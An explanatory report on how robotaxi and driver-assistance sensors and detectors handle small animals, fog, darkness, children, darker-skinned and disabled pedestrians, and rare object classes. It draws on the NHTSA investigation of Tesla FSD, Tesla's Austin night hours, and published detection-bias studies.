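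Waymo (2026) says that its lidar can distinguish small objects such as pedestrians beside large ones such as vehicles, by day and by night. Pedestrians are much easier to detect than small animals or debris. Lidar also has limits unrelated to darkness. Glass and polished metal can deflect the pulse away from the sensor, and the strong return from a highly reflective sign can hide a dim object beside it. The sensor also needs a clear line of sight to the object. Globes reports that a Waymo car killed a cat in San Francisco in 2025 and that, according to the company, the cat ran underneath as the car was pulling away.

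### Fog, rain, snow and dust

Fog scatters light out of its path, and the loss grows exponentially with distance. Define the visibility *V* as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5% of its true value. At a distance *R*, the share of contrast that survives in daylight is then about

e^(−3*R*/*V*)

In dense fog with a visibility of 100 metres, 27% of the contrast is left at 44 metres. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fraction of its light that is left is the square of that, or 7%. The lidar in the example, which has a range of 200 metres in clear air, could detect the same 10% surface up to about 48 metres away in this fog, so it would barely detect the kitten at 44 metres. The droplets also reflect part of each pulse, which produces false points near the car, and a filter strict enough to remove them could also remove the kitten's ten points.

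How well a camera can detect the kitten in fog depends on the time of day. At noon each pixel might collect 10,000 photons, and the pooled ratio for the kitten in this fog would still be about 13, although uneven asphalt would lower it somewhat. At night the headlight beam has to cross the fog twice, as the lidar pulse does, and it also lights up the fog in front of the lens. If this scattered light roughly makes up for what the fog removes, so that each pixel still gets 100 photons, the pooled ratio falls from 4.9 to 0.35, which is too low to detect the kitten. So lidar has a large advantage over a camera in clear darkness and a smaller one in fog, and in thick fog by day it may have none.

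Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, far larger than a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. This makes radar the best of the three sensors for finding a stopped lorry in fog, though it is little use for detecting an animal as small as a kitten.

Rain weakens light less than dense fog does, because the drops are larger and much further apart. Wet surfaces cause most of the trouble. A film of water makes asphalt reflect like a mirror, so light from the car's headlights bounces forward instead of returning to the camera. The road looks black, with bright streaks where it reflects other cars' lights. Lidar pulses bounce away in the same way, leaving gaps in the data where the road should be. Drops on a lens blur everything behind them, and spray from a lorry's tyres can appear in lidar data as a solid object. Heavy rain also reflects some of the radar signal, though usually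 not enough to hide a vehicle.

A single snowflake is big enough to return a lidar pulse. Slush stuck to the bodywork can block any of the sensors, including radar. Snow on the ground hides kerbs and lane markings, which makes the map harder to use, but it would make a grey kitten much easier for a camera to detect.

Dust affects light much as fog does, and it also settles on lenses. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes a talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, showed sensor data from a dust storm in Phoenix. The camera image was almost blank, but the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. How well this result applies to other dust storms depends on how thick the dust was, because dust also weakens lidar pulses. In Dolgov's other example, a tree branch caught on a Waymo car and the car's wipers could not remove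 it, so the car used its remaining sensors to drive back to the depot.

### EA26002: supervised driving in poor visibility

A federal investigation into Tesla also concerns glare, fog and dust. NHTSA opened it as a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, after four crash reports, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on March 18, 2026. It covers the Beta and Supervised versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which customers use in their own cars and which require a driver to watch the road. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported in October that the investigation covered 3,203,754 vehicles and was still under way.

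The alleged defect concerns the FSD software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. When it opened the analysis, NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether that software gives the driver enough time to respond. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

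On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-point questionnaire, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with an August 12 deadline. Several of the requests go to the heart of the camera question:

- Tesla had said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" removes the effect of glare. The agency wants a technical description, all test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.
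- It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These are the measurements that would replace rough arithmetic like the kitten's.
- It wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras.
- It asks why an update in 2024 changed the colour of the degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

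The letter doesn't support Potter's claim that this investigation "overlaps directly" with the problem of pets at night. It does not mention animals, and the investigation covers only the Beta and Supervised versions of FSD, not the robotaxi service. According to a footnote, a vehicle's headlights may overcome darkness, so a dark street alone does not meet the agency's definition of reduced visibility. OKDiario's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) treats the two matters separately for the same reasons.

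The investigation still has some bearing on robotaxis because, as Popa notes, they use the same cameras. A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so if its software doesn't detect that fog or glare has cut its detection range, nothing prompts the car to slow down.

### Tesla's night hours in Austin

The pets post accompanied an announcement that Tesla's Austin service would stay open an hour later. Its closing time has changed repeatedly:

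| From | Austin service closes at |
|---|---|
| June 2025 (launch) | midnight |
| Early September 2026 or before | 10pm |
| October 2, 2026 | 11pm |
| October 17 | midnight |
| October 22, for the Grand Prix weekend | 1am |
| November 11 | open 24 hours |

Lambert gives the launch hours and the extension to 11pm. Tesla announced the extension late on a Friday evening in the United States, so the posts are dated October 3. It's unclear when the 10pm limit began, but 凤凰网's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026) reported it in early September for six cities, including Austin. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercabs take over Austin's F1 weekend* (2026) reports the later October changes. On November 11, Texas time, Tesla announced round-the-clock service in every city where it operates, in a post that the Hindi-language outlet Amar Ujala (2026) reproduces.

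The table is only a rough guide to how well the cars could detect animals. The sun sets in Austin soon after seven in early October, so cars that stopped at 10pm were already driving in the dark for more than two hours every evening. Closing early reduced encounters with dark-coloured pets but did not eliminate them. Musk did not say in his post, as OKDiario points out, whether the 11pm limit depended on the work on pets, and he gave no figures for how many animals the cars had met or braked for.

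All-night service began less than six weeks after that post. In September, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had said that 24-hour operation would follow once the company had integrated a technology planned for version 15 of its driving software. He did not say which technology. Tesla released the first builds of version 15 to some customers on November 21, ten days after the robotaxis began running all night. In the release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better detection of small animals and road debris, and describes a new vision network that customers' cars and robotaxis share.

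The robotaxis may have had parts of that software earlier. If so, Tesla may have largely solved the problem by November. It may instead have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, or have kept the hours short for other reasons. The company published no detection rate before or after the change that would help to decide between these explanations. Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026) notes that Tesla did not say in its November announcement how many cars would run at night or whether all of them would be without staff on board.

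### The case for cameras alone, and the case against

Most developers of driverless cars long agreed that a car needed several kinds of sensor. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* dates Tesla's break with that view to 2016. The argument for relying on cameras has roughly four premises:

1. People drive with their eyes, so images contain enough information for driving.
2. Software trained on enough driving can extract that information at least as well as people do.
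3. Lidar costs too much for what it adds.
4. Lidar and radar sometimes contradict the cameras, and this makes the car less safe.

The first two, if true, show only that cameras are enough. To show that a car is better off without lidar, Tesla needs the third or the fourth.

In the talk Electrek describes, Waymo's Dolgov agreed that human driving proves eyes are sufficient for roughly human performance, but he objected to using that as the standard. People also run over cats at night, so their ability to drive using their eyes doesn't reassure a company that wants its cars to be far safer than human drivers. In the longer extract in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he says that with weak sensing the safety curve "flattens out way too early". He may well be right, but neither account of the talk includes a measured curve or the level of safety at which it flattens.

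The second premise holds only where the camera receives enough light to capture the information. The kitten example suggests that this is often the case at 25 mph but often not at 45 mph. An operator can therefore make the premise true within its own service area by driving slowly on dark streets, though rides will take longer. Neither side discusses this option much, though it is probably the cheapest way to protect pets with cameras alone.

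Musk originally objected to lidar's cost. In 2019 he called lidar "a fool's errand" and described the units as expensive and unnecessary, as Fortune (2025) recalls. That objection is weaker now that the carmaker Rivian, as Potter reports, puts the price of a lidar at a few hundred dollars per vehicle. Dolgov also warns against basing a design on today's sensor prices. A full set of sensors still costs more than one lidar, and Electrek guesses that Tesla's cars remain about $20,000 cheaper than Waymo's, but gives no source.

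According to Popa, by 2022 Musk was calling lidar a seductive local maximum, meaning an approach that brings quick progress and then stalls. Dolgov makes almost the same complaint about cameras.

Musk calls the fourth premise "sensor contention". A badly designed combination of sensors can indeed be worse than one sensor. Suppose a camera and a lidar each detect 90% of animals and their misses are independent. If the car reacts when either one detects an animal, it catches 99%, but it also gets the false alarms of both. If it reacts only when both detect one, nearly all the false alarms disappear, but it catches only 81%, fewer than with the camera alone.

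Modern systems don't have to follow either rule. Dolgov says that at Waymo each type of sensor has its own encoder (a network that converts raw measurements into a form the rest of the software can use), and that the system then fuses the results into a single view. A network trained on such data can learn to give the camera less weight at night and the lidar less weight in fog. Contention would then count against lidar only if the engineering work needed to handle it outweighed lidar's benefit, and Musk has not published evidence that it does.

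Waymo's best-known evidence is the footage from Dolgov's talk in the summer of 2026. Besides the dust storm, it shows people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across a street, lit by neither street lamps nor headlights. Electrek describes the camera picture as close to useless each time and the lidar picture as clean. The clips show that such situations occur and that lidar can resolve them. They are weaker evidence about Tesla, because Waymo chose them and because a picture that looks black to an audience may still contain differences that a network could find in the raw counts. They also provide little evidence about kittens, because a child 1.2 metres tall and 30 centimetres wide would get about 60 lidar points at 44 metres, six times as many as the kitten.

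Crash records can't settle the matter either, since the two companies differ in their maps, software, speeds and service areas as well as their sensors. A fairer test would use one company's cars. Waymo's carry all three sensors, so its engineers can run the same recorded encounters with and without lidar, retrain the network for each set of sensors, and compare how far away it detects each animal. Waymo seems to have done something similar. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company found, while training its models, that visibility was far better with all three sensors than with any of them removed. But that finding doesn't include a detection distance, and OKDiario found no published figures from either company for a case like a grey cat at night.

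## Uncommon pedestrians

Size, light and contrast limit what the sensors record of any object, including a person. The detector adds its own limits because it learned what people look like from recorded examples, most of which show adults standing or walking in ordinary clothes. Since at least 2019, researchers have checked whether detectors miss some people more often than others. Detectors clearly miss children more often than adults. The best-known result on darker skin has mostly disappeared from later versions of the study that reported it. There is hardly any evidence on wheelchair users from a car's point of view.

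### Skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran eight published detectors on street images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. They divided the pedestrians into two groups by the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades how skin reacts to sunlight. Annotators disagreed too often about small figures, so the test used only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

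The result depends on how closely a detector's box has to fit the one drawn by hand. Fit is usually measured as the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. When a detection needed an overlap of 75% to count, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At 50%, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. For someone half a metre wide, a box of the right size can be off to one side by up to 7 centimetres (a seventh of its width) and still meet the 75% standard, or by up to 17 centimetres (a third) and still meet the 50% standard. An error between those limits could matter when a car passes close to someone, but it would rarely affect whether the car brakes.

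Wilson and colleagues then looked for the cause. The gap remained when they excluded partly hidden people, and when they used only daytime images. It reversed in night images, but that test included only 15 darker-skinned people. They also retrained one detector, counting each darker-skinned example three times as much. Its score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only slightly.

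The paper estimates that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by up to 17 points, which is more than the gap itself. It also reports that the gap appeared in many models, but they were all tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weak evidence about anyone else.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, measured miss rates directly. A miss rate is 100% minus the recall rate, and they counted a person as missed if no box overlapped theirs by at least 50%. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Their study has been through several versions, the last of them titled *Bias Behind the Wheel* (October 2024), and one of its main findings changed on the way:

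| Difference in miss rate, in percentage points | Early version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Children above adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Darker skin above lighter skin | 7.52 | 0.44 |
| Women above men | 1.10 | 1.19 |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, account for nearly all of the early skin-tone gap. Both missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people, which works out at 306 of 789, against 8% and 11% of lighter-skinned people. The average gap across the other six detectors was 0.24 percentage points. In the last version, YOLOX and RetinaNet each miss under 6% of darker-skinned people at every level of image contrast. The identical early counts look more like a shared processing fault than two separate weaknesses, though this is a guess from the numbers.

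Papers still repeat the old finding that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* itself has an introduction that lists skin tone as a significant bias just before giving the gap of 0.44 points. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) credits Li and colleagues with showing the old finding.

It remains plausible that detectors perform worse for darker-skinned people in poor light. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for this group in low light. But neither of the two main studies supports the claim that detectors generally fail to find darker-skinned people.

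### Children

The gap for children held up through every version. Li and colleagues labelled 591 children and 19,524 adults, all at least 50 pixels tall and with little or nothing hiding them. The table gives miss rates from the last version (the adult figures come from a random 80% of the adults):

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
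| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The two best detectors miss one adult in 20 and one child in four, so high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment. These two detectors also have the highest ratio of child to adult miss rates. With 591 children in the sample, chance could move a 26% miss rate by three or four points either way, which is far less than the gap between children and adults. An earlier study by Brandao, which *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* summarizes, found that older detectors that didn't use neural networks also missed children more often.

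Darkness widened the gap a little, from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. Rain barely changed it, with the average miss rate rising from 18% to 29% for adults and from 39% to 51% for children. Li and colleagues suggest that rain might reduce the bias, because three of the detectors no longer showed a statistically significant difference in wet weather. But all the rainy-weather rates for children are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the sample contained just 20 of them, and even a large gap can fail a significance test with so few.

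These are misses in single images, and they do not mean that a car would fail to detect one child in four. With the camera from the kitten example, a child 1.2 metres tall is 50 pixels high at 44 metres, the stopping distance from 45 mph. A detector that misses the child at that distance may well detect her at 30 metres, which is early enough to stop from 25 mph. Miss rates also depend on the confidence threshold. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 0.75, the miss rate for pedestrians of all ages rose from 34% to 61% for ALFNet and from 6% to 11% for Cascade R-CNN. ALFNet may therefore have drawn boxes around some of the children it "missed", but with scores below the threshold.

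### Telling the causes apart

Detectors could miss children because the training data contained few of them, because children are small in the image, because their outline differs from an adult's, or because they are hard to distinguish from the background. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

Size in the image alone can produce a large gap between the miss rates for children and adults. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people under 100 pixels tall and 5% of taller ones, whatever their age. If 80% of the children in the test are under 100 pixels, it misses 33% of children (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5). If only 30% of the adults are under 100 pixels, it misses 15.5% of adults. The gap is 17.5 points, close to the one Li and colleagues measured.

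They did find that the boxes around children and the boxes around undetected people both tended to be small. That is consistent with children being missed because they look small in the image, but it doesn't test that explanation. A test would match each child with an adult of the same height in pixels, who would usually be farther away, and compare the miss rates. If the gap disappeared, size would be the cause, and a sharper camera would help more than extra pictures of children. If the gap remained, something else about children would be making them harder to detect.

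A detection gap between children and adults that disappears in this test still matters on the road, because a child appears smaller than an adult at the same distance and is harder to detect. Testers can match pedestrians on pixel height to learn what to fix, and on distance to learn who is at greater risk.

To find out whether a shortage of training examples causes the gap, researchers have to change the training, as Wilson and colleagues did with their weights. Li and colleagues instead varied the test set, randomly removing up to 80% of the adults, and found that the gap hardly changed. This was to be expected, since the detectors were the same and a random sample of adults has about the same miss rate as all of them. The check shows that the measurement is stable, but not how adding more children to the training data would affect the gap.

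Their contrast test, which found no clear pattern for age, has a similar weakness because it measured contrast over the entire image. A white van and a bright sky can give an image high contrast overall, even when a child in a dark coat is nearly invisible against a dark hedge. The test should instead compare each person with the few pixels around them.

### Posture and mobility aids

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how a pedestrian's outline affects detection, using 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Annotators had marked the joints of everyone in the images, so software could work out how each person was standing and which parts of the body were hidden. The eight detectors they tested did worse on people with their legs together, with straight arms, or seen from the side. Poor detection of people seen from the side is a concern because they are often crossing the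 car's path.

Miss rates rose most when people's legs were hidden. With a threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was about 30 points higher for people with a hidden ankle than for people whose ankle was visible, while the difference for a hidden nose was only about 4 points. Part of the ankle difference arises because a parked car that hides an ankle usually hides much of the leg as well. If detectors rely heavily on legs, they might also have trouble with someone kneeling, someone in a long costume, a parent behind a pram or a person in a wheelchair, but the study does not test these cases. As a partial check for size, the study repeats every comparison on people at least 110 pixels tall, but that group still includes people of very different heights in the image.

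Most research on detecting people with mobility aids concerns settings other than driverless services. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed graduate students using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a Montreal car park, with the camera on a four-metre pole. They trained seven detectors to distinguish nine kinds of pedestrian. The best had a mean average precision of 49.5% across the nine kinds and several thresholds for overlap between predicted and true boxes. This score depends on both finding people and classifying them, so a detector loses points for confusing a wheelchair user with someone pushing an empty wheelchair, though a car should brake for either. The students did not normally use mobility aids, and the camera's view was unlike that from a car's bonnet.

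Other image collections represent road scenes no better. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with over 17,000 images from hospitals and other indoor places, and another of 5,819 images. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, gathered 467 images to help vehicles accommodate wheelchair users as passengers. Their set shows why a few examples aren't enough, since wheelchairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, and the occupant or a bag can hide the parts that identify one. The models they tested did well on clean images and worse on heavily blurred ones.

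Liu and colleagues write that the large datasets recorded from vehicles don't separate people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. nuScenes is a partial exception because it labels wheelchairs and pushchairs, but its standard detection benchmark scores neither, so a developer could top that benchmark with a detector that never finds a wheelchair user.

People lying in the road are missing from the statistics for another reason, their low height in the image. Li and colleagues kept only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues only those taller than 60. Someone lying down is perhaps 30 centimetres high. With the same camera as before, that person reaches 50 pixels at a distance of 11 metres, too close for a car at 25 mph to stop. Filters meant to remove distant, doubtful figures therefore also remove people lying down at every distance from which the car could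 still stop.

### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested finished cars instead of research models. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level American guidance recommends for crosswalks. They dressed the dummy in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The table shows by how much each car's automatic braking cut its speed with dipped headlights, where 100% means that it stopped in time:

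| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux | slowed | 84% | 100% |
| White | slowed if the street was lit | 34% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

Over 167 trials, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%.

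The result for the strips is striking because they help drivers recognise a pedestrian at night by outlining the moving limbs. On a lit street, the Honda and the Mazda both slowed for a dummy in plain black, but neither slowed at all when the same dummy wore strips. Low contrast can't explain this, because the strips add contrast. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of one human shape. If so, the systems failed to recognise the dummy's outline. This kind of trial is good at isolating such a failure because only the strips changed.

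Radar didn't guarantee a response to the strips either. Two of the three cars had it as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that didn't respond must have had radar. The Mazda braked harder for the jacket than for plain black clothing on an unlit street, but less hard at 20 lux.

Kidd and Spivey tested only three cars and one dummy, with at most three trials of each combination, which is too few to estimate a failure rate for the market. They also didn't test the clothing that road workers wear, which has the strips on a fluorescent background. The motoring organisation AAA has since tested the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, its effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. AAA also found that pedestrian safety systems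 avoided the pedestrian in 60% of night tests in 2025, up from none in 2019, so the technology is improving quickly, although clothing can still prevent detection.

Detecting people who wear reflective strips matters more for a robotaxi than for a driver aid, because these people include police officers and road crews whose signals the robotaxi has to obey.

### From research detectors to robotaxis

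An operator could fairly object that these results don't describe its cars. Most of the detectors in these studies are several years old, judge one image at a time and use a single camera. A robotaxi tracks a child over dozens of frames, and its operator can add any difficult recording to the training data. Most robotaxis also have lidar, which measures the shape of a person wearing reflective strips as easily as that of a person wearing black. The braking systems in the IIHS tests assist a driver who remains in charge, so their designers may accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

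For these reasons, the detection gaps are probably smaller on the road, but outsiders can't check because the large operators do not appear to publish miss rates for children, wheelchair users or any other group.

In 2023 the news site The Intercept obtained internal documents from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children*, Cruise acknowledged in one safety assessment that its cars might not take extra care around children. The company had recorded so few events involving children that it had little data for estimating the risk, and it lacked a precise classifier for them. The Daily Beast reports that in one test drive, a car recognised a child-sized dummy but still struck it with a mirror at 28 mph. As a temporary workaround, Cruise ran fewer cars during the day, when more children are about, according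 to Futurism.

Cruise denied that its cars were failing to detect children or to take appropriate care around them. In Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, the company said that its cars avoid an obstruction before they classify it, that it had already made fixes, and that the car in the dummy test was going faster than Cruise's cars were allowed to drive on any road. The first point is a fair answer about a child already in the car's path, but it doesn't cover a child still on the pavement, where the car has a reason to slow down only if it recognizes the small figure as a child.

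## Animals and other classes with few recorded examples

Cruise had few recordings of children, and driving datasets contain even fewer animals. A few classes make up nearly all the labelled objects in any such dataset, and researchers call the remaining classes the long tail.

nuScenes, the public dataset from Boston and Singapore, is a good example. Annotators drew boxes around objects of 23 classes, at two moments in every second of recording. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* reproduces the official counts, from which the last column follows by division:

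| Class | Boxes | Share of all boxes | Lidar points per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.3% | 77 |
| Adult | 208,240 | 17.9% | 10 |
| Debris | 3,016 | 0.26% | 22 |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.18% | 5 |
| Animal | 787 | 0.07% | 7 |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.04% | 24 |
| Ambulance | 49 | 0.004% | 45 |

Cars, adults, barriers, traffic cones and trucks make up 89% of the 1.17 million boxes in the nuScenes dataset. There are 627 car boxes for every animal box. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between the most common and rarest classes, which fits the counts for cars and ambulances.

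An animal that stays in view for ten seconds gets 20 boxes, so at that rate the 787 animal boxes would come from only about 40 animals. Caesar and colleagues also chose the 1,000 scenes by hand and deliberately included some with animals, so the same amount of ordinary driving would probably contain fewer.

Researchers often drop classes with few examples. For the standard nuScenes detection task, Caesar and colleagues merged or removed classes with fewer than 10,000 boxes, and animals were among those removed. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) also left out animals because they occur so seldom in driving. Newer datasets also have few animals. In *DrivIng* (2026), they are one of the two least common of 12 classes. The dusk recording contains none, so researchers cannot use it to measure how well a detector finds animals at dusk, when deer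 are especially active.

### Why detectors neglect rare classes

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a single number that adds up its errors over all the examples. A common formula charges −ln *p* for each object, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that *p* is 95% for cars and 5% for animals, with 627 cars to each animal. Raising *p* for the cars to 96% cuts the loss by

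627 × ln(0.96 / 0.95) = 6.6

while raising *p* for the animal all the way to 95% cuts it by

ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9

A one-point improvement on cars is therefore worth more than twice as much as solving the animal problem completely.

Many detectors counter this imbalance with a modified formula, the focal loss. It typically multiplies each object's loss by (1 − *p*)², so objects that the network already handles well add very little to the total. In the example, the 627 cars together then contribute 0.08 and the single animal contributes 2.7. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) reports that lidar detectors trained with a focal loss still scored below 5 out of 100 on rare classes. The imbalance is only part of the problem, because forty animals are too few to learn from. A network can memorise those dogs, along with the pavements behind them, and fail to recognise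 a new dog.

Imbalance also affects confidence scores. nuScenes has 101 adult boxes for each child box. Suppose a detector sees a small, blurred figure, and a child is 20 times as likely as an adult to look like that. At the nuScenes ratio, the odds that the figure is a child are 20 to 101, so the correct score for "child" is 17%, which is below most thresholds. Outside a school, where there may be as many children as adults, the odds are 20 to 1 and the correct score is 95%. Scores that are well calibrated on the training data can thus be badly wrong at a particular place and time of day. Engineers can correct the scores, but they need examples to do so, and setting aside a fifth of the animals in nuScenes would provide only about eight.

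Rare objects are also easy to confuse with common ones. Seven lidar points could come from a dog, a bag or a small bush. Peri and colleagues found that lidar detectors locate rare objects well but often misclassify them. Classifying a crouching dog as debris is dangerous because the driving software then treats it as an object that won't move.

Missing every animal in nuScenes would lower overall recall by only 0.07 points, so the overall rate hides such failures even more than in the earlier example with four animals. Averaging over classes instead of objects would give animals far more weight, but the standard benchmark doesn't include them as a class. It also merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one class, "pedestrian". Fewer than 1% of the boxes in that class are children, so a detector could miss every child and lose less than one point of pedestrian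 recall. Peri and colleagues criticise the benchmark for this.

### Making better use of the same examples

The simplest remedies are resampling, which trains the network on rare objects more often than they occur, and reweighting, which increases their share of the loss. Neither adds any animals to the data, so a network trained 100 times on each of 40 animals has still learned from only 40 different animals.

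Resampling also distorts the scores. A network trained on equal numbers of children and adults would give the blurred figure a "child" score of 95% on every street, including those where 17% is correct, and would raise many false alarms. Peri and colleagues tried to limit this by turning off resampling for the last five of 20 rounds of training. For one lidar detector, the score on rare classes rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but for another it fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Both detectors' scores on common classes fell, by 3 and 12 points.

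Another approach uses a hierarchy of classes. Peri and colleagues gave every object three labels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object", and trained the network to predict all of them. The network can then learn what children have in common with other people from the many adults in the data. This training raised the scores of both lidar detectors on common classes, but on rare classes one gained 0.8 points and the other lost 0.5. A follow-up, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), reports that such training helps both rare and common classes.

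A hierarchy could also serve as a fallback on the road. If the network gives an object a 30% chance of being a dog, 25% of being a cat and 20% of being a fox, no species passes a threshold of 50%, but "animal" does, with a combined 75%. That label is enough for the planner to allow for a sudden move. If the network can't tell an animal from a blowing bag, the tracker may still report a moving object. Peri and colleagues used the broader labels only during training, so they didn't test this fallback.

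Combining sensors produced a larger gain. A filter keeps a lidar detection only if a camera detector has found something nearby. Together with the hierarchy, the filter raised the score for strollers from 0.1 to 31.6, largely by removing false alarms. It could be harmful at night, since it would delete a grey kitten that only the lidar had found.

### Finding or borrowing new examples

An operator can search its recordings for more examples of animals. Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes from 150 miles of driving, which a fleet that drives two million miles a week covers in about 45 seconds. Labelling everything would be far too expensive, so the hard part is choosing what to label.

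One method is active learning, in which people next label the images the detector is uncertain about. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the makers of nuScenes used it for nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 images. They chose about 75% of the images because a detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes, bad weather and darkness, and sampled the other 25% evenly to avoid strong biases. The even sample matters because a detector can confidently mistake a kitten for plain asphalt, and a search based on uncertainty would then miss the image.

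More driving adds examples of every class, but some classes will still be rare. With a thousand times as much data, 40 animals would become 40,000, but most would probably be dogs and cats, and there might still be only a few horses.

Developers can also make synthetic examples by copying the lidar points of a recorded dog into another scene, rendering a dog in a simulator or producing one with an image generator. This gives them exact labels and control over distance, light and posture. But a network may learn to recognize artifacts of the synthetic data instead of the animal, such as edges that are too clean or noise that real sensors don't produce. Developers can rule this out only by testing on recordings of real animals, and they have few of those.

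Pretrained vision-language models have produced the largest recent gains. They learn from huge numbers of captioned internet pictures, in which strollers and dogs are common. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses OWLv2, which was trained on over 10 billion image-text pairs. A user types the name of an object, and OWLv2 draws boxes around whatever matches it in a picture. *FOMO-3D* then estimates how far away each box is with a second pretrained model, refines the position with lidar, and merges the results with those of an ordinary lidar detector.

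The table gives the nuScenes scores that Yang and colleagues report. Each score is the average precision out of 100, averaged over the classes in the group. Common classes have more than 50,000 labelled objects each, and rare classes have fewer than 5,000.

| Method | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | cameras | 52.3 | 31.6 | 1.4 |
| CenterPoint, trained on all classes (2022) | lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
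| CenterPoint with hierarchy and camera filter (2022) | both | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 |
| Late fusion, from the 2023 follow-up | both | 77.9 | 59.4 | 20.0 |
| FOMO-3D (2026) | both | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |

Between 2022 and 2026, the score for rare classes rose about eightfold, while the score for common classes changed little. Common classes still score 52 points higher. FOMO-3D scores 88.9 on cars, 90.7 on adults, 40.1 on strollers and 29.8 on children. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 8.8 on children.

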